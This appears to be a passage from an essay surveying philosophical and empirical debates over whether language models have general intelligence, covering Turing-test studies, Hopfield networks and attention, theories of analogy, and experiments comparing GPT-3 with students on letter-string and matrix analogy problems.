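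The interrogators' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Verdicts that took ignorance as a sign of a human were among their most accurate, so a machine could fail by showing too much knowledge. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

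The result also depends on who asks the questions. The students, who could ask each other about campus life, were harder to fool than the online participants. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. In another test it describes, among rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the bodily side of climbing. Rapaport borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and a system might well pass a friendly test but fail an aggressive one. Passing Turing's test is thus good evidence that models can hold a short conversation as people do, but weaker evidence about other aspects of intelligence.

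### No bright line

Chen and colleagues hold that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. In the extracts that Daily Nous printed, they add that we can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however good it is at sums.

They propose judging language models by the kind of evidence we already use to judge one another. We listen to people and watch them solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and grow more confident that they understand as the evidence builds up. Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent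 creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. In February 2026 they judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, so do the models.

In much of their article, they argue that intelligence does not require features the models lack. It does not require perfection, since people have false memories and biases. It does not require a body, because we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. Initiative is not required either, because the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately but only when asked, would be intelligent. They also argue that needing a huge amount of text does not rule out intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

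Critics reply that the article moves between two ideas of intelligence. It defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks a human can do, which makes humans the standard. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found it odd that Chen and colleagues then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to require motor skills or contact with the physical world. The radio alien may well be intelligent, but if it lacks abilities that people have, it may not meet their definition. Another commenter, Will Conner, similarly objected that our readiness to call the alien intelligent does not show that it has general intelligence, which on one respectable view requires carrying knowledge across domains, forming new goals in new situations, and pursuing them flexibly.

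Chen and colleagues could answer Story by saying that catching a ball is not a cognitive task. Their definition would then use people only to set how wide a range of thinking a system must cover, without requiring it to think as people do or to move. This answer works, but someone has to decide which human abilities count as cognitive. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and leaving it out favours systems that work mainly with text. The choice of tasks therefore affects how systems compare, as the weights do in the example of systems A and B.

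Conner's point about goals is harder to answer by example. The Oracle case shows only that we are willing to call a passive source of good answers intelligent. A better reply would be that an employee who waits for instructions still has general intelligence if they could set goals when necessary. But that reply makes the ability to set goals a requirement after all, so Chen and colleagues would need evidence that the models have it.

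*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, objects to the article's slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). "AGI" brings to mind film robots and is often used interchangeably with "superintelligence", although Chen and colleagues expressly separate the two. This is a fair complaint about wording, but it doesn't affect the evidence. The post's more serious objection is that human-level intelligence is a mixed set of related abilities, so AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. Maudlin's objection that good answers could come from a giant look-up table is different because it concerns how a system produces its answers, and it would apply even if there were only one ability to test.

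### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the grab-bag idea into a full account in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. No finite thing could achieve every goal in every environment, so general intelligence is a matter of degree. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to sort and weigh them. If one plausible formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give it a very different number.

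They also doubt that "human-level" is a good mark on a scale. The standard shifts, because people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. Preferring our own strengths is also arbitrary. Nobody calls us stupid because we can't detect electric fields in water or because almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Likewise, it would be a poor reason to call a language model stupid if it failed on a server in the desert without power.

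Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence strange to the extent that it doesn't think as we do. They expect AI to be the strangest intelligence we have met, combining superhuman results with errors that few people would make. Their main example is image recognition, where researchers can alter a picture in ways no person would notice and make a program label it as something else entirely. An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. This challenges critics who took the errors as proof that such programs never grasped the categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people lack intelligence. They are also cautious about successes, and hold that a high score on an IQ test does not show broad ability in a machine.

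The primatologist Frans de Waal had already argued against ranking animals on a single scale of intelligence. In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), he described many kinds of minds, each specialised for a way of life. Clark's nutcracker, a North American mountain bird, hides thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds most of them again months later, which few people could do. De Waal also agreed with Darwin that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Both claims can be true, since related species can differ by degree in many abilities at once.

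De Waal describes how gibbons did badly on tests in which they had to pick things up from a flat surface, and researchers thought them less clever than other apes. The primatologist Benjamin Beck realised that a gibbon's long hands are made for gripping branches. In a test that involved pulling strings, he raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problem. Anyone who excuses a language model's mistake as a blind spot should likewise have to identify the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. Otherwise, the idea of strange intelligence could excuse every failure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that bizarre errors are not enough *on their own* to show a lack of general intelligence. Their definition is about range, so a wide pattern of failure would count against general intelligence by that definition too.

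The claim that every weighting is arbitrary is too strong. A formula that gave 99% of the weight to spelling would be worse than one that gave some weight to planning, and a hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors has good reasons for its own weights. The defensible claim is that many weightings are reasonable, and that they can give different scores to a system with uneven abilities.

### An evaluation without a scale

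Tim Crane takes a more radical view. He regards "intelligent" as a judgment of how well someone thinks. In the interview with Arnold, he accepts that scientists can study human cognitive capacities, but he thinks AI researchers are mistaken to look for the general form of intelligence in order to build it into a machine, because there is no such thing. He regards calling a high score on IQ tests intelligence as a narrow choice of definition.

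Crane infers that there is no single scale of intelligence for people, machines and animals, and therefore no such thing as superintelligence. The first step needs more than the premise that "intelligent" is a word of praise, because "plays chess well" is also praise, and chess players have a numerical rating that predicts who will win. It also needs Crane's other premise, that the standards for intelligence change with the context, unlike those for chess. The step to superintelligence fails under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that beat people at nearly everything would meet that definition under almost any weights, just as system A would have outranked B by winning all four tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is less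 likely than one with a mixture of strengths and gaps, but that prediction may be wrong.

Crane does give a yes-or-no answer about minds. He thinks that a mind requires a single point of view, and that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, in conflicting voices, has none. One could reply that each conversation is a separate subject, though an odd and short-lived one. His objection to a scale of intelligence does not depend on this argument.

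### If everything has some intelligence

A broad definition of intelligence can also make the question trivial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that even the simplest thing that uses information to reach its goals will succeed in some environments. In *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* (Western University, 2025), Carson Johnston proposes defining intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively by interacting with an environment. On this definition, a system with one such function has some intelligence, and a system with more functions has more. Johnston admits that the definition may be "too deflationary to be useful."

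Searle raised this objection to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He said that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is no longer about the mind. Someone who holds the degree view can reply that a property everything shares, such as mass, is still worth measuring if things have very different amounts of it. The generous definitions also don't include everything, since a stone has no goals and uses no information.

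The comparison with mass works only if intelligence has a scale, so it doesn't help Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that there is one. They can list which goals a thermostat reaches, and in which surroundings, and do the same for a language model. The two lists would differ enormously and be more informative than a single number, but the word "intelligent" would then add little to them.

Counting the functions a system can compute doesn't solve the problem either. Johnston suggests that the ability to compute anything computable could mark maximal intelligence. An ordinary laptop has that ability, apart from its limited memory, so it would score as high with no software installed as with the best program in the world. Kenny Easwaran, in another comment on Daily Nous, notes that a universal machine usually takes much longer to do a task than the specialised machine it imitates, and could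 be much less intelligent for that reason. A measure of intelligence has to include what a system actually does, and how fast, as well as what it could do in principle.

On the most generous definitions of intelligence, even a thermostat might have some, so saying that language models have some is true but uninformative. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about general intelligence, which thermostats and calculators clearly lack. Their claim about language models could therefore be false, which makes it worth arguing over.

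## Associative memory and analogical reasoning compared

Critics of language models often say that the models only associate, while people reason. The claim is more plausible if "associate" doesn't mean looking up answers in a table, since a model is far too small to hold such a table. An associative memory returns the stored item most similar to a partial or noisy cue, so it can respond to cues it has never received before. Analogical reasoning carries a pattern of relations from one case to another whose surface features may differ. The two are easy to distinguish by definition but much harder to distinguish inside a system that combines many simple steps.

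### How an associative memory works

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that could retrieve a whole reference from a fragment, such as a 1941 physics article by Wannier and somebody else. Ideally, it could do so even if the name were misspelt. A filing system that requires the volume and page number could not find the article from that fragment.

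The network has N units, each either on (1) or off (0), with a connection between every pair. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the connection between any two units that are in the same state in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if their states differ. Recall starts with the units set to match the cue. Each unit then adds up its connections to the units that are on, and switches on if the total is above zero and off if it is below. The units do this one at a time, in random order, until nothing changes. Hopfield showed that no switch can raise the quantity E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ is the connection between two units and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are their states. The network therefore settles at a low point of E, and the stored patterns are such low points.

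Hopfield tested a network of 30 units with five stored patterns. The network reached the pattern nearest the cue more than 90% of the time when the two differed in up to five units, but only about 20% of the time when they differed in twelve. About a tenth of random starting states led to stable states with no obvious meaning, so the network sometimes "recalled" something that nobody had stored. A network of N units could hold about 0.15N patterns, or 15 patterns for 100 units, before recall went badly wrong. Overloading it made all the patterns irretrievable.

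Importantly, Hopfield's network settles on one answer when cues are mixed. Given 60% of one cue and 40% of another, it would most likely return the answer to the first. The linear networks that came before it returned a similar mixture of the two answers, which was usually meaningless.

### Attention as a retrieval step

Later researchers made such networks favour close matches much more strongly over poor ones, which raised their capacity enormously. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended these "modern" Hopfield networks from on-off units to continuous numbers. Their update rule is

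ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

Here ξ is the cue, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and β sets how sharp the retrieval is. The rule has three steps:

1. Compare the cue with each stored pattern by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This gives a similarity score sᵢ for each pattern.
2. Turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, using pᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ). This is the softmax function.
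3. Add up the stored patterns, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, we can describe three birds by whether they fly, swim and sing, writing 1 for yes and −1 for no. The stored patterns are duck (1, 1, −1), robin (1, −1, 1) and penguin (−1, 1, −1). The cue is (1, 0.5, 0), for a bird that flies, probably swims, and may or may not sing. Its score is 1.5 with the duck, 0.5 with the robin and −0.5 with the penguin. One update gives these results:

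| β | Weight on duck | Weight on robin | Weight on penguin | Result (flies, swims, sings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | (0.40, 0.34, −0.34) |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.82, 0.51, −0.51) |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | (1.00, 0.96, −0.96) |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | (1.00, 1.00, −1.00) |

When β is low, the result is close to the average of all three birds. When β is high, the result is the duck, and the memory has filled in that the bird doesn't sing, which the cue didn't specify.

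With β at 1, repeating the step with each result as the next cue makes the results settle near (0.31, 0.97, −0.97), a mixture of about 64% duck and 35% penguin, instead of reaching the duck pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues call such mixtures metastable states, and show that they arise when some stored patterns resemble each other and differ clearly from the rest. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats them as a drawback and offers a rule that retrieves stored patterns exactly. But this mixture also captures what ducks and penguins have in common, that they swim and don't sing, so blending can produce something like a category.

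Ramsauer and colleagues noticed that their rule has the same form as attention in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each token supplies three vectors: a query that serves as the cue, a key that queries are matched against, and a value that goes into the result. Attention computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Setting β to 1/√d turns the Hopfield update into this formula, except that attention adds up the values instead of the matched patterns.

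The match is exact for a single attention unit, or head, that uses the token vectors directly as queries, keys and values. Real transformers instead learn matrices that compute queries, keys and values from each token. A head can therefore find a token by one feature and return a different feature of it, much as we look up a name in a phone book to find a number. The matrices also affect how sharp the retrieval is, because longer queries and keys give larger scores, as a larger β would.

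The stored patterns in an attention step are the tokens of the current text, not the documents in the training data, so this result doesn't show that a model answers by finding the most similar passage it was trained on. What a model learned in training is in its weights, which determine the queries, keys and values.

### Why many retrievals are not one look-up

Even if attention is a form of associative memory, a transformer differs from a single large associative memory because each layer searches a different memory with a different cue. Each layer has its own learned matrices, and the token vectors change from one layer to the next, so the result of one search can help form the next. When a Hopfield network repeats its update, it compares each new cue with the same stored patterns by the same rule until it settles. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in a transformer's first layers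 tended to average over everything, while heads in later layers tended to average over a subset.

The question about Dallas shows why a sequence of retrievals matters. Suppose a system must name the capital, governor, official bird and official flower of the state that contains a given city, for 1,000 cities in 50 states. A single look-up needs an entry for each combination of city and question, or 4,000 in all. A system that first finds the state and then the fact about it needs 1,000 entries for the cities and 200 for the states. If this system learns that a new town is in Texas, it can answer all four questions about the town, while the single look-up needs four new entries. The two-step system generalises, although each step is only a retrieval.

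Computers are a more extreme example. An AND gate is equivalent to a table with four rows, and engineers use gates like it to build machines that can run any program. So a system built from associative parts isn't necessarily limited to association, but it doesn't necessarily reason either. A transformer might use its layers to carry out a chain of inferences, or only to combine many weak clues about which word is likely to come next. Researchers have found attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in the text, but finding out what a model uses these heads for takes further work.

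### Analogy as shared structure

In the standard account of analogy, similarity of features is almost irrelevant. Gentner (1983) pointed out in *Structure-Mapping* that a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to provide power. It doesn't matter to the analogy that both tend to be cylindrical or that their sizes differ. Likewise, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and the analogy is just as good with 200 and 400, although 200 is less like 3 than 2 is.

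Gentner divides what a person knows about something into objects, attributes of objects, and relations between objects. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute, and REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) is a relation. A relation can also connect other relations, as when one event causes another. An analogy maps the objects of a familiar domain, the base, onto those of another domain, the target. Her rules for what else carries over are:

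1. Drop the attributes of the objects.
2. Try to keep the relations between them.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system, and drop isolated ones. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun maps onto the nucleus and the planets onto the electrons. The analogy carries over the relation "revolves around" but not the sun's yellowness, which is an attribute. A preference for relations doesn't explain the whole analogy, though, since "hotter than" is as much a relation between the sun and a planet as "more massive than" is. Of these two, the analogy keeps only "more massive than", because mass belongs to the same system as distance, attraction and orbit. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, but the planet's being colder doesn't affect which revolves around which.

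This theory defines analogical reasoning in a way that a machine could satisfy. Its rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, not its subject, so a program could follow them. Searle would say that such a program understands neither atoms nor suns, but the theory aims to explain how people interpret analogies, not where meaning comes from. It also assumes that someone has already divided the knowledge into objects, attributes and relations, though deciding which relations to notice is often the hard part of making an analogy.

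Gentner places analogy and ordinary similarity on a continuum. Comparing another star system to our solar system carries over both relations and attributes, while comparing an atom to the solar system carries over mostly relations. Many comparisons fall in between. So even people who think analogy is essential to intelligence need not draw a sharp line between systems that use it and systems that don't.

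### Copying a change to a string of letters

Hofstadter and Mitchell's *The Copycat Project* focused on how people choose a description in the first place. Work on their computer program, Copycat, began in 1983 and used letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, how would you change ijk in 'the same way'?"

If abc changes to abd, and people are asked to change ijk in the same way, almost everyone answers ijl. They replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Someone could instead replace the last letter with d, which gives ijd, or replace every c with d, which leaves ijk unchanged. Both rules fit the example, but people find these answers much less compelling. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, Mitchell (2001) argues that people who live in the real world have learned, or evolved, to describe things at a useful level of abstraction.

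Other puzzles require people to change the rule:

| abc changes to abd, so | Common answer | What changes in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| iijjkk changes to | iijjll | "Letter" becomes "group of letters" |
| kji changes to | lji | "Rightmost" becomes "leftmost" |
| mrrjjj changes to | mrrkkk, or less often mrrjjjj | For mrrjjjj, "next letter" becomes "next group length" |
| xyz changes to | xya, or less often wyz | For wyz, "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" and "next" becomes "previous" |

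Hofstadter and Mitchell call these changes conceptual slippage and think they need a reason. In the xyz puzzle, the reason is that z has no successor. Someone who is stuck may notice that xyz is at the end of the alphabet just as abc is at the beginning. If z then corresponds to a, x corresponds to c, and the change has to run backwards. The same reversal would be silly for ijk, because k has a successor.

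Copycat has a network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "group" and "opposite", and the distances between them shrink or grow as the program works on a puzzle. It chooses its next small task partly at random, so it can reach unusual answers but usually finds the common ones. Hofstadter and Mitchell placed its design between rule-following programs and neural networks. Copycat shows that a system doesn't have to be purely associative or purely rule-based.

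The letter puzzles have an important weakness as tests of intelligence. Nothing in logic makes ijl correct, so a score partly measures how far the solver shares human preferences. Their strength is that researchers can easily change them. Some have tested language models on puzzles that use an invented alphabetical order. If the new order puts q after k, a solver that applies the rule will answer ijq, while one that has seen many puzzles in the ordinary alphabet might still answer ijl from habit.

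### People often miss analogies too

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people recognise a familiar problem when its details change, as they would if human reasoning depended only on structure. It used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will destroy neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

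Beforehand, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. Other participants read about a general who uses the same arrangement to put on an impressive parade. Some participants got a hint that an earlier story might help, but were not told how.

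| What participants had read | Hint? | Share who proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story among two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story among two unrelated stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story alone | No | 41% of 17 |

The difference between 92% and 20% is very large, though few people were tested. Those who got no hint had remembered the story about as well as those who did, recalling about 34 of its 43 statements against 32. Yet Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the 15 people without a hint had noticed the analogy and used it. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and again found that a hint led to significantly more analogous solutions.

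Whether people notice an analogy seems to depend partly on how alike the cases look. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) wrote that beginners often use earlier examples when learning subjects such as statistics or programming, but that people transfer solutions without prompting much less often between different subjects that look unalike. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), earlier researchers concluded that people retrieve cases from long-term memory mainly by surface features rather than shared relations, but others have since disputed this.

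On this account, people use something like an associative memory to find a relevant case, then use its relations to solve the new one. The hint helps them find the case. A language model that fails to use an analogy might have trouble with either step, so researchers should test it with a hint before concluding that it cannot reason by analogy. The parade story also suggests that the second step can succeed to different degrees. It contains the same solution as the fortress story, but its problem is less like the doctor's, and it helped fewer people.

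### Are association and rule-following two systems?

Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, argued that the mind contains both kinds of process. His associative system works by similarity and by what often occurs close together in time. His rule-based system works on symbols, including variables that can stand for anything. When we work out change at a cash register, for example, sometimes the answer comes to mind right away and sometimes we have to calculate it.

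Sloman's main evidence is that people can find two contradictory answers convincing at the same time. In a puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. About 80% to 90% of people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right if we read the options literally, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many people who accept this explanation still feel the pull of their first answer. Sloman attributes that pull to association, since Linda resembles a feminist, and the correction to rules.

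Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, reply that two answers need not come from two systems. About 30% to 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the feminist movement, and on that reading their answer may be reasonable. They also object that Sloman combines several distinctions that don't match. For example, some programs weigh many uncertain clues at once, which sounds associative, but do so by explicitly following the laws of probability. Sloman grants that a rule can describe any process that appears associative.

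One of the distinctions Sloman combines comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who separated inferences a network makes by settling once from those that need a sequence of settlings, with different items filling the roles each time. Gigerenzer and Regier praise this distinction for being definite, and it fits the Dallas example well. But they point out that it differs from the distinction between similarity and rules, since solving the Linda puzzle takes only one rule.

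They suggest instead that an inference is associative if and only if overlapping features or closeness in time can account for it, whether it takes one step or many. One attention step seems to qualify, since its scores measure how well a query's features match a key's. But which items match depends on what the features are. Suppose a network represents both the c in abc and the k in ijk as "the last letter of a rising sequence". The two letters will match because their features overlap, and an analogy between the strings requires the same match. So an associative memory can find analogies if something has already computed features that describe relations. To decide whether a language model only associates, we would need to know which features it computes and whether it can compute new ones for an unfamiliar problem.

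### A difference between people and other animals

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that a gap of this sort separates human minds from those of all other animals. Many animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but Penn and his colleagues claimed that only people reason about relations between relations, and about the roles things play in a system whatever those things look like. Some animals can learn to distinguish a display of identical pictures from a display of different ones, but Penn and his colleagues replied that an animal can do this by responding to how varied the display looks, without any concept of sameness.

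If they are right, analogy marks a real boundary between human and animal minds, which Darwin thought differ only in degree, as de Waal does. This is a better reason for a binary view than a single puzzle that some system fails, because the claim covers many abilities and explains them all in the same way. But Penn and his colleagues describe the gap as a difference in how closely minds approximate a system of symbols, and an approximation can be better or worse. Their evidence also concerns animals without human language. A language model learns from text full of analogies, comparisons and explicit statements about relations, so it might acquire abilities that no animal has. It might also learn to imitate the wording of analogies without the underlying ability, so we can't settle the question about models from the argument about animals.

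### The trouble with "interpolation"

Put another way, the sceptical claim is that language models can interpolate between training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. These terms have a clear meaning when the inputs lie on a line. If we have measured the boiling point of water at altitudes from 0 to 3,000 metres, estimating it at 2,000 metres is interpolation and estimating it at 5,000 metres is extrapolation.

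To extend this to more dimensions, mathematicians use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard definition, in which a prediction interpolates if the new point lies inside the hull or on its edge, and otherwise extrapolates.

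With many dimensions, almost every new point is outside the hull. Suppose we have 1,000 examples, each described by 1,000 independent features. A new example has a 99.8% chance of falling within the range already seen on any one feature, but only about a 14% chance of doing so on all of them. Even then, it may be outside the hull, which is smaller than the box formed by those ranges. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That is about 10^13 examples for 100 dimensions and about 10^28 for 200.

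Real images gave the same result. Balestriero and colleagues took the features that a trained network computes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept random subsets of those features. With 10 features, 90% of new images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that classifying images requires significant extrapolation in a space of 64 features, though it describes the extent of that extrapolation as limited.

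Data with a simple underlying pattern can have this problem too. On a clock face with twelve hour marks, the point for half past one lies between two marks, so we would ordinarily call finding it interpolation. Yet it is outside the hull of the marks, because the straight line joining the two marks cuts inside the circle. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with data on a curved path, where one number is enough to specify each point.

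They conclude that models in use today are extrapolating, and that whether a model interpolates in this sense doesn't indicate how well it generalises. This refutes the claim that models can only interpolate, if "interpolate" has its standard mathematical meaning, but it doesn't show that models generalise impressively. A program that only retrieves the answer of the nearest training example also extrapolates by this definition whenever the new point is outside the convex hull of the training data.

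Critics of language models usually make a less formal claim, that the models handle new cases only if they are similar in kind to the training cases. That may be true, but testing it requires a measure of similarity, and text has no obvious one. The letter puzzle with a new alphabet is worded almost the same as the original, yet a remembered answer is of little use in solving it. Counterfactual tasks change one of the usual rules of a familiar problem so that a remembered answer fails. They avoid the need for a similarity measure by specifying exactly what has changed.

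### What the accounts predict

An associative memory that compares surface features should do worse as a problem looks less familiar, while a system that maps relations should not, as long as it can recognise them. Results for people suggest a combination of the two, in which surface features affect whether someone thinks of the right case but matter less once they have it in mind.

A lower score on a new alphabet isn't enough to identify the cause, because a relational reasoner also has to keep the unfamiliar order in mind, which makes the task harder. Researchers can check for this by asking which letter follows k in the new alphabet, without any analogy. The kind of mistake is also informative. If the new order puts q after k, answering ijl suggests habit, while answering ijd suggests a different rule. The second column of the table applies only to associative memories that compare surface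 features, because one with relational features would behave like a system that maps relations.

| What changes | Associative memory using surface features | Mapping of relations | Associative retrieval, then mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface wording, such as a fortress story retold about firefighters | Accuracy falls as the wording gets further from stored examples | No change if the relations stay the same | Accuracy falls when the solver has to find the earlier case alone, and recovers with a hint |
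| Alphabet, such as q following k | Answers follow the ordinary alphabet | Answers follow the new order, with some errors from the extra work | Answers mostly follow the new order, with occasional lapses into the old one |
| Order of the answer options | Choices may shift towards positions that held the right answer in similar examples | No change | A small shift, mainly when the solver is unsure |
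| Domain, such as letters replaced with unfamiliar symbols | Failure unless the new items resemble stored ones | Success if the solver can see the same relations in the new items | Frequent success with a hint, and much less without one |

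## Analogy tests given to models and people

Since 2022, researchers have given language models and people the same analogy problems, then altered the problems to see whose accuracy fell. Most of the debate concerned GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced, so those scores are out of date. But the arguments about what a wrong answer means also apply to newer models.

### GPT-3 against students

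In 2008, Keith Holyoak, Penn and Povinelli argued that only people reason about relations between relations. Holyoak later helped test whether a language model could reason by analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 four kinds of problem without training it on them, and compared its answers with those of people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

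One kind of problem, the digit matrix, was invented for the study, so GPT-3 could not have seen it in training. Digit matrices are a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. In one easy example, the rows are 2, 3, 4, then 3, 4, 5, then 4, 5 and a blank, so the answer is 6. Harder ones combine up to three rules. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type, though the best student got everything right. When solvers had to produce the answer themselves, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds, which is enough to raise a score of 60% to about 74%.

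Another 57 students solved letter strings like the Copycat puzzles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs. Both did worse when the second string differed from the first in more ways, for example if its letters were doubled and in reverse order. GPT-3 also matched or outperformed people on three of four sets of word analogies.

Students did better than GPT-3 at picking which of two stories better matched a first story. In one example, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to get some to find out, but they are too high to reach. In one possible match, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but they cost too much. In the other, the girl wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The first is the better match because the girl's low opinion, like the mule's, comes first and leads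 to the wish to check. GPT-3's odds of picking the better match were only 0.37 times those of the 54 students, 15 of whom were right every time. In a first trial, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the tumour problem from Gick and Holyoak's experiments. Without any other story, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the fortress story, it proposed converging rays and matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. When the fortress story came with two unrelated stories, GPT-3 suggested the injection again until a prompt told it to consider the earlier stories. Many of Gick and Holyoak's participants had also needed that hint. The trial was informal and unscored, but memory of the published puzzle is a poor explanation for the result, because a model that remembered the answer should have given it from the start.

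### Shuffling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar letter-string problems, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss such problems. Hodel and West also argued that beating people proves little, because adults would beat children on the same problems and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy.

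They then made the problems less familiar. They shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order above each problem, and they made some changes skip a letter, so that "next" became "two places later". The table gives examples of the six types of change that Webb and colleagues had used. The shuffled alphabet is xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse.

| Type of change | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet, two places at a time |
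|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd to abcde | xylk to xylkb |
| Move the last letter forward | abcd to abce | xylk to xylb |
| Move the first letter back | bcde to acde | lkwb to xkwb |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde to abcde | xlwwft to xlwft |
| Fix a wrong letter | abcwe to abcde | xlwrt to xlwft |
| Sort the letters | adcbe to abcde | xlfwt to xlwft |

Hodel and West gave 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington 18 problems each, and gave GPT-3 50 problems of each type. With both modifications, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the problems right on four of the six types. It did about as well as before only on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question. The students did about as well on the modified problems as on the originals.

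### One shuffled problem in full

Suppose that, in the same shuffled alphabet, qahv changes to qahm. What should kwbf change to?

1. Compare qahv with qahm. The first three letters stay the same, and v becomes m.
2. Find v and m in the alphabet. It runs v, g, m, so m is two places after v.
3. Describe the change without naming the letters: replace the last letter with the one two places later.
4. Find the last letter of kwbf, which is f. The alphabet runs f, z, t.
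5. Replace f with t, which gives kwbt.

The likely wrong answers have different causes. A solver that reverted to the ordinary alphabet, where h is two places after f, would answer kwbh. A solver that copied the letter m would answer kwbm, following a valid but less abstract rule. One that noticed a step forward but misjudged its size would answer kwbz.

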